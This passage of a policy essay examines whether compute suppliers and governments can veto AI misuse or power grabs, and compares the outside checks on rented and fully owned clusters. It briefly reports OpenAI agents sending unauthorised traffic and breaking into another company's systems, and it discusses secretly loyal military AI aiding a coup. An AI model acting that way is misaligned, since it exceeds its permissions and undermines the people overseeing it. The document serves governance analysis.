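The commentary also cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that models with published weights trail the leaders by only six to nine months. Kimi K3's results suggest that the lead is limited. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July it scored 32% on ExploitBench, well short of Mythos Preview but not far behind the best public models of the spring. A six-month lead gives little lasting control over a market, but it could be long enough to win a political struggle, especially if AI speeds up AI research and the lead grows.

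Vetoes do little to widen access, because a halt can take the best model away from people but can't give it to anyone else. In June the export order kept all customers from using Mythos 5 for two weeks. The order restricted foreigners, so Anthropic's American employees could apparently have kept using the model inside the company. A veto over sales can therefore leave the developer as the only user of its best system. Hadshar prefers measures that spread access, such as ensuring that legislators, courts and investigative journalists can use the best AI, as presidents can.

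### What a veto needs in order to restrain misuse

A veto can restrain misuse only if its holder learns of the misuse, acts in time, is independent of the misuser and survives any retaliation. It also fails if the misuser has a substitute or a copy of the model elsewhere. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes similar conditions inside organisations, where somebody needs enough information, authority, independence and time to stop a dangerous decision. The paper points out that outside evaluators of AI companies can observe and warn but can't stop anything.

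**Learning of the misuse.** A utility knows how many megawatts a site draws, but a model may draw the same power whether it is planning a coup or helping with homework. The utility would have to learn about the coup from the news or an official. A cloud provider can often tell a training run from ordinary use, but it usually can't see what a customer's model produces. Microsoft's headquarters learned about the phone recordings from journalists.

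The developer often knows more than either. Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations in 2025, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. This knowledge is little help if the developer is the one misusing the AI. Developers also miss things. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised network traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. By then the agents had broken into parts of another company's systems.

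Suppliers can stop a coup only if they act in time. A utility can open a breaker in seconds once it has decided to, though generators may keep the machines running. Microsoft took 50 days to act on the Guardian's report. Davidson describes a common tactic in military coups, in which the plotters call the senior commanders together, announce that everybody supports them, and succeed if nobody objects. That would be over in far less than 50 days. An executive coup gives suppliers far more time but no obvious moment to act. Hadshar warns that people may struggle to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent shift in power.

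Some veto holders aren't independent of the people they would need to check. The governor of Texas appoints the commissioners who regulate the state's utilities, so a utility there would be a poor check on a governor or a developer he protected. Cloud providers have commercial ties to developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and would lose money by halting its work. Amazon still told officials about the Fable 5 bypass, but reporting a flaw in Anthropic's safeguards is easier than accusing a business partner of trying to seize power.

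A supplier that uses its veto has to survive any retaliation. Microsoft risked little by offending Unit 8200, which had no authority over the company. A utility that cut off a project the president favoured would face regulators, lawsuits and perhaps an order to restore the power. The federal government might also try to use the Defense Production Act to keep a supplier from withdrawing.

Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers in a coup try to join whichever side they expect to win. A utility's managers would have the same incentive. They might cut the power if they thought the coup would fail, but few would want to be the only people who had opposed a successful one.

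Someone misusing AI compute benefits when veto holders hesitate, because the machines keep running until somebody acts. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10% of a military's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing. A data center's suppliers also help a misuser by doing nothing. If chips had expiring licences, or training runs needed several parties' signatures, doing nothing would stop the work.

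A veto over compute is weaker when its target can switch suppliers or run a copy of its model elsewhere. A developer that uses several clouds can survive the loss of one, and Unit 8200 moved its recordings elsewhere. A copied model is even harder to stop. Two ordinary AI servers with sixteen H100s between them have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to run a one-terabyte model slowly for a few users at a time. A group that lost a site the size of Colossus 1 could still run a copy of its best model in an office building with a generator.

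Running the millions of AI workers that Hadshar has in mind would take whole data centers, not two servers. Vetoes are therefore a better check on power that comes from the amount of computing than on power that comes from using a uniquely capable model a few times.

Even an optimistic estimate leaves a large gap between having a veto and restraining misuse. Suppose each of six suppliers has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the five conditions. A single supplier meets all five about 3% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the six can restrain the misuse is

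1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)⁶ ≈ 17%.

These numbers are invented, and suppliers' failures are unlikely to be independent. If one supplier misses a secret, the others probably will too, which makes the true chance lower. A cloud provider is a better check than a utility because it knows more and can target a single customer. But neither is reliable against a developer that keeps its misuse secret, or against a government that can give orders to both.

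### What vetoes cost

A supplier with a veto can use it to demand more than the agreed price. Economists call this hold-up. Mawson allegedly kept control of its customer's machines over a small bill for late fees, and SpaceX could threaten to use its exit right to raise Anthropic's rent.

Hold-up gets worse as the number of vetoes grows. Suppose a cluster earns its developer $100 million a year after running costs, and six suppliers can each stop it. If one demands an extra $20 million, the developer can pay and still make a profit. If all six do, the demands total $120 million, so the developer would do better to shut the cluster down, and the suppliers would get nothing. Long contracts reduce this danger by fixing prices in advance, but they make it harder for a supplier to withdraw when it has a good reason.

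Vetoes can also serve private or political ends. Musk could decide that Claude harms humanity when his own company would benefit from the chips. The Stimson Center commentary notes that the export order followed a public clash over the military's use of Claude, and warns that governments can use safety measures to discipline a company they dislike. The timing is weak evidence of a political motive, because Amazon's researchers had found a real bypass. But nobody had to prove misuse before halting Fable 5. Because its holder can act without proof, a veto is fast but also easy to abuse. The government then traded its veto for promises about future models.

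A developer that fears such demands has a strong reason to own its power plants, buildings and chips. xAI installed its own turbines, and Anthropic has started leasing chips that it places in dedicated data centers. If enough developers do the same, the vetoes that were supposed to restrain them will disappear.

### Google and the pressure to own everything

Google already combines most of these layers in one company. It designs AI chips called TPUs, owns data centers, runs a cloud business and develops the Gemini models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Google has roughly a quarter of global AI computing power. According to Epoch AI, Google had more than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs.

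When Google runs Gemini on its own chips (TPUs) in its own buildings, no landlord can evict it and no outside cloud provider can suspend its account. Nvidia could refuse to sell Google chips, which would hurt its cloud business but do less harm to work that runs on TPUs. Most of the remaining vetoes belong to utilities, governments, armed attackers and the factories that make Google's chips, though the factories can only slow Google's growth.

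Owning all the compute therefore removes the cloud provider, the supplier best placed to notice misuse and stop it precisely. The electric utility can still act as a check, but a much less precise one.

Integration also has benefits. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) notes that it can lower costs and make services work together better. It also keeps other companies' staff away from the machines, so fewer outsiders could copy a model by attacking the hardware it runs on. Whether someone should prefer that Google run its best models in its own buildings or depend on other companies therefore depends on whether they mainly fear theft, which favors the first, or Google itself, which favors the second.

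An integrated company can also hold vetoes over its rivals. Integration can reduce the number of outsiders who can stop Google without reducing the number of companies Google can stop. Google rents computing power to Anthropic, and Marciniak warns that several competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. A customer that has built its software and trained its staff around one provider may find it expensive to leave.

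With fewer outside checks, the staff inside an integrated company matter more. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to name the person who can stop a training run or a release, say when that power took effect, and publish how often challenges have changed a decision. They would treat a stopping power that nobody has used or tested as an unproven claim. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord to stop the whole factory, and managers may not punish them for it. An engineer at an AI company would need similar protection to be a real check on her employer, but that protection would still come from the employer.

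### Counting two things

An assessor could describe control over a cluster by counting how many separate decision-makers, other than the developer, can halt it and how many can commandeer it. Both counts would include only powers over machines that are already running.

The rented cluster in the table follows the arrangement at Abilene, where the buildings and the chips have different owners. The owned cluster is hypothetical and belongs to a company like Google. Both counts assume that the site can't run for long without the grid, that it has several network carriers, and that no attacker can reach it.

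| Outside party | Rented cluster | Fully owned cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Can halt | None, because the developer owns the building |
| Utility and state regulator, counted as one | Can halt | Can halt |
| Cloud provider that owns the chips | Can halt and commandeer | None, because the developer owns and runs the chips |
| National government | Can halt and commandeer | Can halt and commandeer |
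| **Can halt** | **4** | **2** |
| **Can commandeer** | **2** | **1** |

The rented cluster has twice as many outsiders of each kind. The cloud provider accounts for all of the difference in the second count and half of the difference in the first. Renting adds a supplier that might stop the developer, but that supplier might also take the developer's machines or model, a risk that an assessor who reported only the vetoes would miss.

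The government's power to commandeer is the least certain entry, because no court has tested the Defense Production Act on an unwilling AI developer and the Act's powers to compel may soon lapse. A cautious assessor could give a range of 1 to 2 for the rented cluster and 0 to 1 for the owned one.

The counts also depend on whom the assessor suspects of misuse. If it is the president, the national government no longer counts as a check. Three outsiders could then halt the rented cluster, but only the utility and its regulator could halt the owned one. If the utility would also obey the president, no outsider could halt the owned cluster.

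A single ownership figure would show none of this. If each cluster had 100,000 of the world's ten million chips, each would count as 1%, although one is subject to twice as many outside vetoes as the other. Ownership figures would also count the rented chips as the cloud provider's, even though the developer's model runs on them.

The same thing happens with real data. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI's share would be very small by this measure, because it owns very little of the hardware it uses. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s by then, probably more than any other developer. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, came second at about 1.58 million.

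The two laboratories used similar amounts of computing power, and given the uncertainty, DeepMind may have used more. But OpenAI's suppliers could have stopped much of its work, while DeepMind's main supplier was its own parent company. Neither usage nor ownership figures would show this difference.

An assessor could work out much of the first count from leases, utility filings and company announcements. The second count is harder to establish, because filings such as SpaceX's and Anthropic's don't show who runs the control plane or holds the encryption keys.
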